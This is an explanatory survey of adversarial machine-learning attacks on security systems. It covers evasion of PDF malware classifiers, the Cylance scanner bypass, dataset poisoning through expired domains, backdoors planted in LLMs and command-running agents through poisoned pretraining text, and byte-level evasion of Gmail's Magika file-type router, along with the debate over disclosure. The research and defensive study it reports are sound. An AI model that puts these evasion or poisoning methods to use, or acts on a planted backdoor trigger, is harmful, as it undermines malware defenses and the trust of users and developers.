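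When the attacker knew only the features, mimicry lowered the median score to 42% and the gradient attack lowered it to 34%. When the attacker also knew the training data and the learning algorithm, mimicry lowered it to 28%. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed in every version of the test except mimicry with knowledge of the features alone. The features-only gradient attack worked even though its substitute classifier classified just 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly.

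PDFrate's designers, Smutz and Stavrou, had simulated an attack before releasing it. Their attacker gave the six most important features random values typical of legitimate files. This badly damaged detection, but including such examples in the training data fixed the problem. Smutz and Stavrou had changed only the feature values, however. When Šrndić and Laskov tried the same attack with real files, it hardly worked, because they could modify only five of the ten most important features and each change altered other features. A detector trained to resist that attack caught fewer than 10% of Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry files. Training on the mimicry files themselves restored detection.

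The designers had therefore prepared for an attack that was impractical with real files and missed one that worked. However, Šrndić and Laskov tested only one of PDFrate's three models, and the operators did not retrain that model. They also acknowledged that anyone who knew what to look for could trivially detect their changes.

### A search among working files

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of turning features back into files by altering the files themselves. Their attacker does not need to know the detector's parameters or exact features, but can submit any number of files and see the scores. Their program uses a method of trial and selection called genetic programming. It makes 48 variants of a malicious PDF by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects, using material from three legitimate PDFs. It then tests every variant and further alters the most promising ones, for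 up to 20 generations.

The measure of promise, called fitness, combines two tests. For PDFrate it is

fitness(z) = 0.5 − PDFrate's score for z, if z still behaves maliciously

fitness(z) = the lowest possible value, if it does not

A variant with positive fitness is therefore a working malicious file that PDFrate classifies as benign. To check whether each variant still worked, Xu and colleagues opened it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with an old version of Adobe's PDF reader. The sandbox recorded which internet addresses the malware tried to contact, and the researchers compared them with the addresses the original file tried to contact. The program replaced variants that had stopped working and reused sequences of changes that had succeeded on earlier files.

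The archive held 10,980 malicious PDFs, but only 1,414 showed network activity in the sandbox. After the researchers repackaged the files and removed duplicates and broken files, 1,384 remained. PDFrate caught 1,378 of these but Hidost caught only 502, missing almost two thirds before any attack despite its excellent test scores. The experiment used the 500 files that both detectors caught.

The search found evasive variants of all 500 files for both detectors. On one desktop computer, it took just under six days for PDFrate, or 16 minutes per file, and about two days for Hidost. The researchers used a local copy of PDFrate with 135 features to avoid burdening the online service. For 162 files, a single change was enough to evade PDFrate. In one example, adding pages reduced the score from 0.998 to 0.43, and the most influential feature was the number of fonts. Most malware in the training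 data contained no fonts because its creators hadn't included any text. PDFrate had learned to rely on this, although fonts don't affect whether the exploit works.

Hidost's designers had built it to resist evasion, and the strongest attack they could think of had increased the number of missed files from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Yet 761 of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost had only gained features, the kind of attack the designers had considered. The rest had lost at least one feature, so the earlier assumption that attackers cannot safely remove content was also wrong. Variants that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files, but variants that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two.

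*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) corrects the perfect result against Hidost. The researchers found a bug that had made the attack program evaluate the wrong features. After they fixed it, the attack failed on 16 of 100 test files. It failed on only 2 of 100 against a later version of Hidost, whose designers had merged similar paths to make evasion harder.

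Since the search depends on scores, Xu and colleagues suggested hiding them or adding random noise to them, but doubted that this would solve the problem. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes a search that needs only the detector's yes-or-no decisions. It counts how many random changes it takes before the detector accepts a file and how many before the malware stops working, and uses these counts in place of a score.

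### Conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out a general description of such attacks. The attacker applies a sequence of changes T to a file z, and the new features are

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where δ is the change in features that the attacker wanted and η is the side effects. In Šrndić and Laskov's example, the attacker wanted the length of the author's name to stay at zero, and the side effect was to raise it to 11. For software, unlike images, φ typically has no usable gradient, so the attacker has to search among possible changes to the file. Pierazzi and colleagues require anyone who proposes an attack to state four conditions.

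| Condition | What it covers | In the PDF experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | What the attacker can add, remove or modify | The 2013 attack only added keywords, while Xu and colleagues also deleted and replaced objects |
| Preserved behaviour | What the altered file must still do | Xu and colleagues compared network activity before and after |
| Plausibility | Whether the file looks genuine to a person who inspects it | The sandbox did not test this |
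| Resistance to preprocessing | Whether simple cleaning or filtering would undo the attack | Šrndić and Laskov's additions would be easy to detect |

No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice the second condition means passing a chosen set of tests. The size of δ has no fixed limit, because a malware author can change thousands of features as long as the file still works, whereas changes to an image must be small if it has to look the same.

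Pierazzi and colleagues used these conditions to criticise earlier attacks. One, on Android malware detectors, added entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components. The app still worked, but a detector could have discarded permissions that the app never used. Their own attack transplanted working pieces of code from legitimate apps into malicious ones. Using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded the detector DREBIN and a version of it hardened against attacks. Each evasive app took a few minutes on average to produce.

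### Training on feature changes or on real files

Adversarial training needs a supply of attacks, and attacks in feature space are much cheaper to produce than working files. Tong and colleagues tested whether the cheaper ones are good enough. They repeatedly attacked a detector, added the successful attacks to its training data and retrained it. In one version, the attacks came from Xu and colleagues' genetic search, run on 40 malicious PDFs. In the other, the attacker changed only the feature values, with a penalty for large changes:

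minimise f(x) + λ × (squared distance between x and x⁰)

Here f is the detector's score. Tong and colleagues then added a condition to this formula that kept "conserved" features at their original values. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the malware. One example is the path to the script that carries the exploit. An automatic procedure found 8 conserved features among Hidost's 6,087, 7 among the 961 in its later version, and 4 among the 135 in a copy of PDFrate.

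The table gives the share of 100 other malicious PDFs for which the genetic search failed to find an evasive variant.

| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on real files | Retrained on feature changes | Same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, first version | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost, later version | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not applicable |
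| PDFrate, yes/no features | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

Retraining on feature changes worked fully for PDFrate, but for Hidost it worked much less well than training on real files. Holding the conserved features constant closed most or all of that gap. To the researchers' surprise, PDFrate also resisted every attack without retraining when each count was replaced with a yes-or-no value, possibly because adding pages to a file that already has some no longer changes that value.

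The ranking reversed when Tong and colleagues tried other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, always evaded most of the detectors retrained on real files. The detectors trained with fixed conserved features caught all of its attacks. MalGAN produces feature values rather than PDFs, but Tong and colleagues counted it as realistic because it only adds features. Placing malicious code inside a legitimate PDF also defeated most of the detectors retrained on real files. Training on real files thus worked well against the attack that produced them but often failed against others, as Šrndić and Laskov had also found.

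Detectors that use only conserved features still miss malware. One that used only Hidost's eight conserved features resisted the genetic search completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware even when it wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate files. Another attack disguised the relevant keywords so that the PDFrate copy could not read them. It completely defeated a detector that used only conserved features, but a detector retrained on feature changes while holding those features constant still caught 98% of the files. Tong and colleagues called this surprising. Their results cover one file type and one family of classifiers. Retraining on feature changes also made some detectors less accurate at very low false-alarm rates.

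### Proving that some changes cannot work

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, trained a neural network to resist whole classes of change. They divided the tree of objects into the 42 branches directly below its root. Their goals included ensuring that no insertion into a single branch, however large, could make a malicious file pass, and that no deletion from a single branch could either.

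The branch that holds the pages covers 1,195 yes/no features, which allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations, far too many to test. Chen and colleagues instead computed limits on the network's output. Suppose one unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and the attacker can set both inputs anywhere between 0 and 1. Its output then lies between −2 and 3. Similar calculations through every layer give a range for the final scores. If the "malicious" score is higher than the "legitimate" score throughout that range, no change of this kind can make the network classify the file as legitimate. During training, the program reduces the worst loss that the ranges allow.

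The table shows the share of 3,416 malicious test files for which they could prove that the detector would still flag the file.

| Training | Legitimate files wrongly flagged | Deletions in one branch | Insertions in one branch | Insertions in all branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 0% |
| For changes in one branch | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Also for insertions in all branches | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

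Real attackers can combine insertions and deletions across many branches, which these proofs do not cover. An improved genetic search eventually got every file past the detector trained for changes in one branch, but it had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. The detector that was also trained for insertions in all branches did better. After three weeks, an attack designed to evade it had still failed on 44% of the files, although Chen and colleagues noted that the attack had stalled and could be improved.

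They also measured how misleading feature-space attacks can be. A gradient attack with no limit on its changes almost always found feature values that evaded several detectors. But when they built the corresponding PDFs, only about 6% of attempts on average produced a working file that evaded detection. Most of the others had lost the exploit. Another attack found evasive feature values for all 3,416 test files against a different type of detector, which never rates a file as safer when content is added, but none of the resulting PDFs was still malicious. However, an attacker who moved the exploit to another part of the file defeated that detector with at most 10 feature changes.

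The main drawback of the provably robust networks is that they raise more false alarms. In earlier work by other researchers, adversarial training raised the share of legitimate files wrongly flagged to as much as 85% for PDFs and 67% for Android apps. Chen and colleagues kept the increase far smaller, but it would still matter to a large email provider. Out of a million legitimate PDFs, the ordinary network would wrongly flag about 700, the one trained to resist changes in one branch 5,600, and the most robust one 18,900.

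## Disclosing attacks on a malware scanner and on web-scraped training data

The researchers who attacked PDF detectors worked mainly with research systems. In July 2019, the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber published a method for evading CylancePROTECT, a commercial malware scanner, and the vendor learned of it the same day. Four years later, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could spend as little as $60 to poison widely used image datasets by changing the pictures used for training. They told the maintainers and helped fix the weakness. Both cases are relevant to an old dispute in computer security over whether finding and publishing flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

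### The Cylance bypass

Cylance, which belonged to BlackBerry, sold a scanner that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. The model came with the product, so anyone with a copy could study it. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how its researchers examined the product's code and found the component that scored files. They then wrote a small program that could run this component on any file, which amounted to white-box access.

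The scanner turned each file into 7,000 features and combined them into a score between −1 (malicious) and 1 (benign). Changing thousands of features looked impractical, so the researchers searched for a few with a large effect. The scanner also compared each file with a short list of known programs and could override the model's score. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added these exceptions to correct mistakes, and that later training might have biased the model itself in favour of the listed programs. They copied harmless content from one of those programs into a well-known hacking tool, which raised the tool's score from −0.85 to above 0.99. This is essentially the good-word attack on spam filters, applied to programs.

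The same addition got the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 past the scanner. When the researchers added the content more than once, it worked for 88.5% of a set of 384 malicious files. They wrote that they were not AI experts. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took them about a week.

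Skylight Cyber called the bypass universal, but BlackBerry disputed this. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published the notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), which gives a success rate of 50% in Cylance's internal tests. CERT/CC judged that an attacker would need little effort whether the bypass was universal or worked half the time.

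The researchers did not warn BlackBerry before publishing on July 18. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight Cyber's chief executive, told SearchSecurity that they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability" and that they were challenging the idea of relying on AI alone. They withheld the content that made the bypass work and gave BlackBerry the technical details after publication.

BlackBerry (2019) soon confirmed the problem and promised an automatic update. On July 21, it announced that it had fixed the scoring on its servers and would update customers' computers within days. It had added checks for tampered features, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It also encouraged researchers to contact it directly.

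CERT/CC expected the update to stop this bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but it did not expect an easy solution to the underlying weakness, because the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave attackers enough room for other bypasses. It inferred this from attacks on image and face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes manipulation harder. The PDF experiments had already provided some, which supports CERT/CC's suspicion. CERT/CC advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with published attack tools. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, repeated the warning in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

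BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (September 6, 2019) reports a test that the company requested from SE Labs, an independent testing firm. SE Labs altered several kinds of malware with Skylight Cyber's techniques and others, and the updated CylancePROTECT blocked every variation. BlackBerry did not say how many files SE Labs tested.

The next day, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, although Cylance had told CERT/CC that the flaw was "fully remediated". Skylight Cyber could not check the business edition. That day it also published the content it had held back, which exposed home users to a ready-made bypass seven weeks after the vendor learned of the problem. Neither BlackBerry nor CERT/CC reported any criminal use of the bypass, but such use could easily have gone unnoticed because a scanner gives no alert for a file it accepts.

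### Poisoning a dataset through expired domains

The largest image datasets are expensive to store and raise privacy and copyright problems, so their maintainers often publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images. Each user then downloads the images from the original websites. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a website may have changed owners since the maintainers collected its address. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name. The new owner can then put any image at the listed addresses, but cannot change the captions. Everyone who later downloads the dataset receives the new images.

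In the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, and older datasets tended to have more. Even on the day that COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because the maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some domains had already expired. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, would have cost at most $60 a year.

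An attacker may need far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues chose captions in LAION-400M whose images they could have controlled for $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack succeeded 60% of the time at making the model mislabel a chosen picture, and over 90% of the time at making a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe.

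The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain has changed hands. To see whether people were still downloading the images, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. They served no images, and offered to return any domain that its owner had lost by accident. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their six domains and made few unrelated requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

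They also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack, namely domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset came out. In Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million images had changed, too many to inspect, so the researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. They therefore seem to have found the weakness before attackers used it, although they searched only two datasets and checked just a sample of the larger one.

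As a repair, they proposed publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If xᵢ is the image that the maintainer saw and xᵢ′ is the one a user receives, the user's program keeps the image only if

H(xᵢ′) = H(xᵢ)

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six datasets now come with hashes. They also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded. But three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes.

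The check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had matching hashes, so a user who requires a match keeps only a third of the dataset. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it.

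The same researchers warned Wikipedia about a related weakness. Many training sets use periodic copies of its articles. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but an attacker who can predict when the copying program will reach an article can edit it just beforehand, so that the program copies the malicious edit before anyone removes it. The researchers estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could get malicious changes into 6.5% of English articles this way, though limits on editing would probably reduce that figure. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or wait a day for corrections before finalising the copy. Waiting a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from about 50% to 90%.

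### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers had usually measured poisoning attacks as a share of the training data, which made large language models look safer because they train on more text. To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 12 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

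The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed 0.1% of the training text, as earlier work had assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones were needed.

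Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened during further training on clean data.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would get there. They simulated the process on saved pages, so they posted nothing on real sites:

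3.4% (the page has comments) × 71.9% (the text extractor keeps them) × 5.5% (the page passes the quality filters) = 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments. Some developers also use another model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of false or slanted claims.

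They then trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor. The models learned this bias. Post-training removed more of it from larger models, leaving about 40% in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 709 million.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues reported the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text of three models and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

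| Model size (parameters) | Trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer would have had no warning. But 0.1% of this training set is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, ten times the number in the 2025 result, the largest agent responded to the rare trigger on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as training sets grow. The figure of 250 documents is therefore well supported for a simple backdoor in a raw model, but probably too low for one that makes a finished agent act.

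### The case for keeping quiet

Skylight Cyber and Carlini's group both assumed that looking for weaknesses does some good. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, questioned this for ordinary software. If a researcher finds a flaw and the vendor announces a repair, attackers learn about the flaw and can exploit anyone who is slow to install the repair. If the researcher says nothing, the flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it independently.

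Let C_public be the cost of the attacks that follow an announcement, C_private the cost of secret attacks before one, and p the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. Rescorla showed that announcing it reduces the expected cost only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Suppose the public attacks would do 100 units of damage and the secret ones 20. Staying silent then leads to 120p units of damage on average, so announcing the flaw reduces the expected damage only if p is above 83%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do less damage than public ones, because fewer people know how to carry them out and heavy use would soon attract attention.

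To estimate p, Rescorla examined a database of published flaws. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws, the rate of discovery in a given program should fall as it ages, but most of the data showed no significant decline. If the supply is nearly endless, two people will rarely find the same flaw. Under the interpretation most favourable to disclosure, people find half of a program's flaws in about two and a half years. Even if attackers would eventually rediscover every flaw, a later cost counts for less than an immediate one. At a discount rate of 3% a year, announcing a flaw at once is worthwhile only if letting attackers find it first would raise the total cost by at least 12%. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort spent on finding flaws, and suggested moving some of it to recovery.

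A critic objected on a mailing list in June 2004 that people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that this was an open question and needed more study. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment later reported that Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws between 2002 and 2004, and that at least 14 of these, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders. Ozment also examined an early version of the operating system OpenBSD and found signs that the number of remaining flaws was falling, although a later analysis found a slower decline.

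A rediscovery rate of 7.7% is not negligible, but it does not satisfy Rescorla's inequality by itself. With p at one in 13, secret attacks would have to do 12 times as much damage as public ones. However, Ozment could count only people who reported a flaw while Microsoft was still repairing it, which usually took under three months. The chance of rediscovery over a flaw's whole life is probably much higher.

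Other people would probably have rediscovered the Cylance and dataset weaknesses. Two people without AI expertise found the Cylance bypass in a week, using a product that anyone could download. Carlini and colleagues noted that criminals already bought expired domains to spread malware and steal data. Using those domains to poison datasets would have been a small change. Ozment gives similar reasons for rediscovery in ordinary software: people use the same tools, and many start looking for a new type of flaw once it is known.

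The harm from publishing an attack also depends on how quickly users receive the repair. BlackBerry updated business customers automatically, which removed much of the delay that concerned Rescorla. Most of the avoidable risk to these customers came in the days between Skylight Cyber's post and the update, and a private warning could have prevented it. Earlier research that Ozment cites found that immediate publication makes vendors more likely to repair flaws, and to repair them faster, but also leads to more attacks. CERT/CC's policy at the time was a compromise that gave vendors 45 days before it published. BlackBerry began releasing its repair after three days.

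### Whether AI is different

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, accepted that publishing software flaws often favours defence, but argued that this "cannot be assumed for AI research". They objected that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from computer security. In their framework, the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether others would make the same discovery anyway.

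Some of these attacks are much easier to defend against than others. The hash check blocks every image swap when a dataset's users apply it, whatever the new image contains. The Cylance update blocked the known bypass, but CERT/CC expected attackers to find others because the model still relied on features they could manipulate. This resembles Rescorla's endless supply of flaws, where fixing one does little to reduce the number left.

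A poisoned language model may be even harder to repair. Graf and colleagues warned that removing the effect might require retraining the model from scratch. Filtering the training data is difficult because a few hundred documents out of hundreds of millions can be enough to poison a model. Hu and colleagues therefore recommended controls on what the finished agent can do, such as isolating it from the rest of the computer or asking a person to confirm risky commands. A developer can add these controls without finding the poison or retraining the model.

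Souly and colleagues argued that publicity about poisoning should still favour defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. A defender who does not know that a small attack can work has little reason to look for one. This argument is strongest for models still in development and weaker for people who rely on a finished model that its developer no longer maintains.

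### Reporting and releasing

The Cylance bypass did not fit easily into the system for reporting software flaws. Its discoverers did not regard it as a software vulnerability, and CERT/CC published a notice about it without a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known software flaw. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, later listed it as AVID-2023-V004 and classified it as an adversarial example against a deployed system. Other developers can learn about a type of attack from such a record, but it does not show whether a particular copy of the scanner is still vulnerable.

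In 2025 and 2026, researchers who studied poisoning made different decisions about what to release. Souly and colleagues published their findings but withheld code and data that might help an attacker. They justified publishing partly by arguing that the attacks were already known and that they had not shown a complete attack, one that survives realistic post-training. A year later, Hu and colleagues showed a backdoor that survived the whole process in small models and released their code. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both papers. Graf and colleagues also released the code for their estimate of what reaches the training data. Developers can use such code to test their own filters and agents before release, but it also saves attackers some work.

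## The flaw in Gmail's file-type classifier

Gmail uses Google's Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type, to help decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing a few bytes of a file could fool Magika and so keep malware away from the scanner most likely to recognise it. Google employees carried out the attack and helped to repair the model before they published, whereas Cylance had to repair its scanner after Skylight Cyber's bypass became public.

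### Routing as a weak point

The most thorough malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every attachment, so Gmail checks attachments in three stages. First, a fast check looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, one or more classifiers identify the file's type and send the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. That scanner then looks for subtler signs of malware.

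A file's name is a poor guide to its type, because the sender can change it. Most older tools inspect the contents using handwritten rules, which can be fragile. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) report that the standard tool, "file", labelled a line of JavaScript as plain text until they removed the spaces around an equals sign. Their classifier, also called Magika, instead learned from 24 million example files. It reads 1,536 bytes, taken equally from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and picks one of 113 types. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed files and false matches, was 99%. The best older tool scored 88%, counting only the types it supported.

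Better routing also made Gmail's users safer. Google's *Magika* (2024) reported that the model let the company check 11% more files with its specialised scanners for malicious documents. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that it sent several million more files a day to scanners for Microsoft Office malware. Removing Magika would therefore have carried its own security risk.

But the router also gave attackers an easier target than a good PDF scanner, which they can evade only by disguising the malware itself. To make Magika mistake a malicious PDF for something else, they only have to alter some of the 1,536 bytes that it reads. If Gmail then sends the file to a scanner for Windows programs, the PDF scanner never examines it.

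Attacks on file-type detection are much older than Magika. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012), Jana and Shmatikov argued that file processing had become "the weakest link of malware defense". They took simple, well-known viruses and altered only the structural data of the files that carried them. Some changes disguised the file's type, and others exploited differences between how scanners and ordinary programs read a file. All 36 antivirus scanners they tested were vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Three of the attacks also got past Gmail's scanner, although they did not know which scanner Gmail used.

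Criminals and state-backed groups have used similar methods. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched published security reports and found 15 attacks involving polyglots, files that are valid in two or more formats. In one, the North Korean group Lazarus used a file that was both an image and a working script. A detector that identifies only the image may never check for the script.

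### A known risk

Magika's developers, Fratantonio and colleagues, had warned that because the model was public, attackers might compute small changes to a file that would make Magika misidentify its type. They wrote that resisting such attackers would take significant work. Gmail adopted Magika alongside its other file-type classifiers because it was more accurate on many important types, and came to rely on it for those types even though it had not been designed to withstand attack.

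The developers had also excluded from their data any files from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that an antivirus engine had flagged, because such files are more likely to disguise their type. This helped keep wrong labels out of the data, but it also means that the 99% score is for mostly ordinary files. It may be lower for the malware that Gmail most needs to route correctly.

Google published Magika's code and parameters on February 15, 2024. Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail was running the same version, and found that it responded to their samples in much the same way as the public model. The two models' parameters were identical, so an attacker could download the public model and use it to develop a white-box attack without sending Gmail any files.

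### Finding the bytes to change

The researchers adapted greedy coordinate gradient, a method that two of them, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, had helped to develop for finding text that makes a language model ignore its safety training. The attacker computes how strongly the loss responds to each byte and selects the most promising positions. The attacker then makes many candidate files, each with one of those bytes replaced, runs Magika on all of them, and keeps the best:

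z ← the candidate z′ with the lowest ℓ(f(z′))

Here f is Magika and ℓ is a loss that falls as Magika gets closer to predicting a wrong type. The attacker repeats these steps until the predicted type changes. The attacker has to test the candidates because a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a byte might change its value from 12 to 200.

Nasr and colleagues first altered files without regard to whether they would still work. They used 1,130 files from Magika's test data, ten for each of the 113 types. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify the file type about 90% of the time, and more than half of the files needed fewer than three changes. Since the test data excluded files that VirusTotal had flagged, most of the files were probably not malware. The test did not measure how often malware would reach an inbox.

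Five bytes are a negligible part of a file of several megabytes, but they are 0.3% of what Magika reads, a proportion comparable to the changes in many other adversarial attacks. Because Magika reads so little, the attacker can ignore the rest of the file.

A real attack also has to meet problem-space constraints. The recipient's computer must recognise the file and open it in the right program, which must be able to read it. The researchers therefore changed only "blind spots", bytes that have no effect on how the file works, such as comments in PDF and JavaScript files, the names of files inside a ZIP archive and text fields in PNG images. They tested seven common formats and eventually succeeded with every file. Changing thirteen bytes was enough in 90% of cases, and Office documents needed the most changes. The files in the Gmail demonstration were the only ones for which the researchers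 checked that the malware still worked.

### One malicious PDF through Gmail

Before testing the attack on Gmail, the researchers got permission from the Gmail team. They found that Gmail also uses file extensions. It refused a file called sample.exe, and it appeared to send any file ending in .pdf straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. The researchers had to remove or change the extension for Magika's classification to matter.

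The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so Gmail's signature check was unlikely to stop it. They altered the file to fool both Magika and older file-type tools, removed its extension, and sent it to a second account they controlled. Gmail delivered it. The file still opened in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, which uses different rules from Gmail's to recognise a file. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

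The demonstration shows that the whole scanning process could fail, but it involved one PDF under conditions chosen to suit the attack. The 90% success rate is only for fooling Magika. Malware would probably have passed through Gmail and been opened by a recipient much less often, since some people would not open an attachment without a familiar extension.

### Making the private model different

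The researchers aimed to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences, not to make it immune to adversarial examples. To do this, they let Gmail's model differ from the public one. They assumed that attackers would know the architecture and training method and could collect similar data, but would not know the private model's parameters. Such attackers can still use transfer attacks.

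The simplest defence was to retrain the model with a different random seed, which gives it different parameters. With ten bytes changed, an attack developed on one substitute model fooled the private model 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a white-box attack. But attackers can train several substitutes f₁ to f_N and look for changes that fool all of them:

minimise (1/N) × [ ℓ(f₁(z′)) + ℓ(f₂(z′)) + … + ℓ(f_N(z′)) ]

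A change that fools one network may depend on an accident of its training. If it fools many networks, it is more likely to exploit something they all learned from the data, which the private model has probably learned too. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used several substitutes this way to attack a commercial image classifier. Against the retrained Magika, adding substitutes made the attack nearly as effective as a white-box attack.

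A different team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much additional substitutes help against image classifiers. Using up to 64 of them, they found that

success rate = α × log N + C

where α and C depend on the target and the attack. Each doubling of N therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, although this cannot continue once the rate nears 100%. Nobody has shown that file-type classifiers follow the same formula. If they do, the first few substitutes are the most valuable, and an attacker can afford those. Magika's developers had trained the original model in a week on one consumer graphics card.

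Also changing the network's architecture forced an attacker with one substitute model to alter more bytes. Attackers could partly offset this by training several substitutes with different numbers and sizes of layers.

Next, the researchers changed which parts of the file the private model reads, moving each of the three sections by up to a few hundred bytes. This greatly reduced the success of attacks developed on a single substitute model. They then trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading randomly chosen sections, and the success rate rose above 90%. Attackers could succeed with fewer substitutes if they first sent the private model files with shifted contents and used its outputs to work out which bytes it reads.

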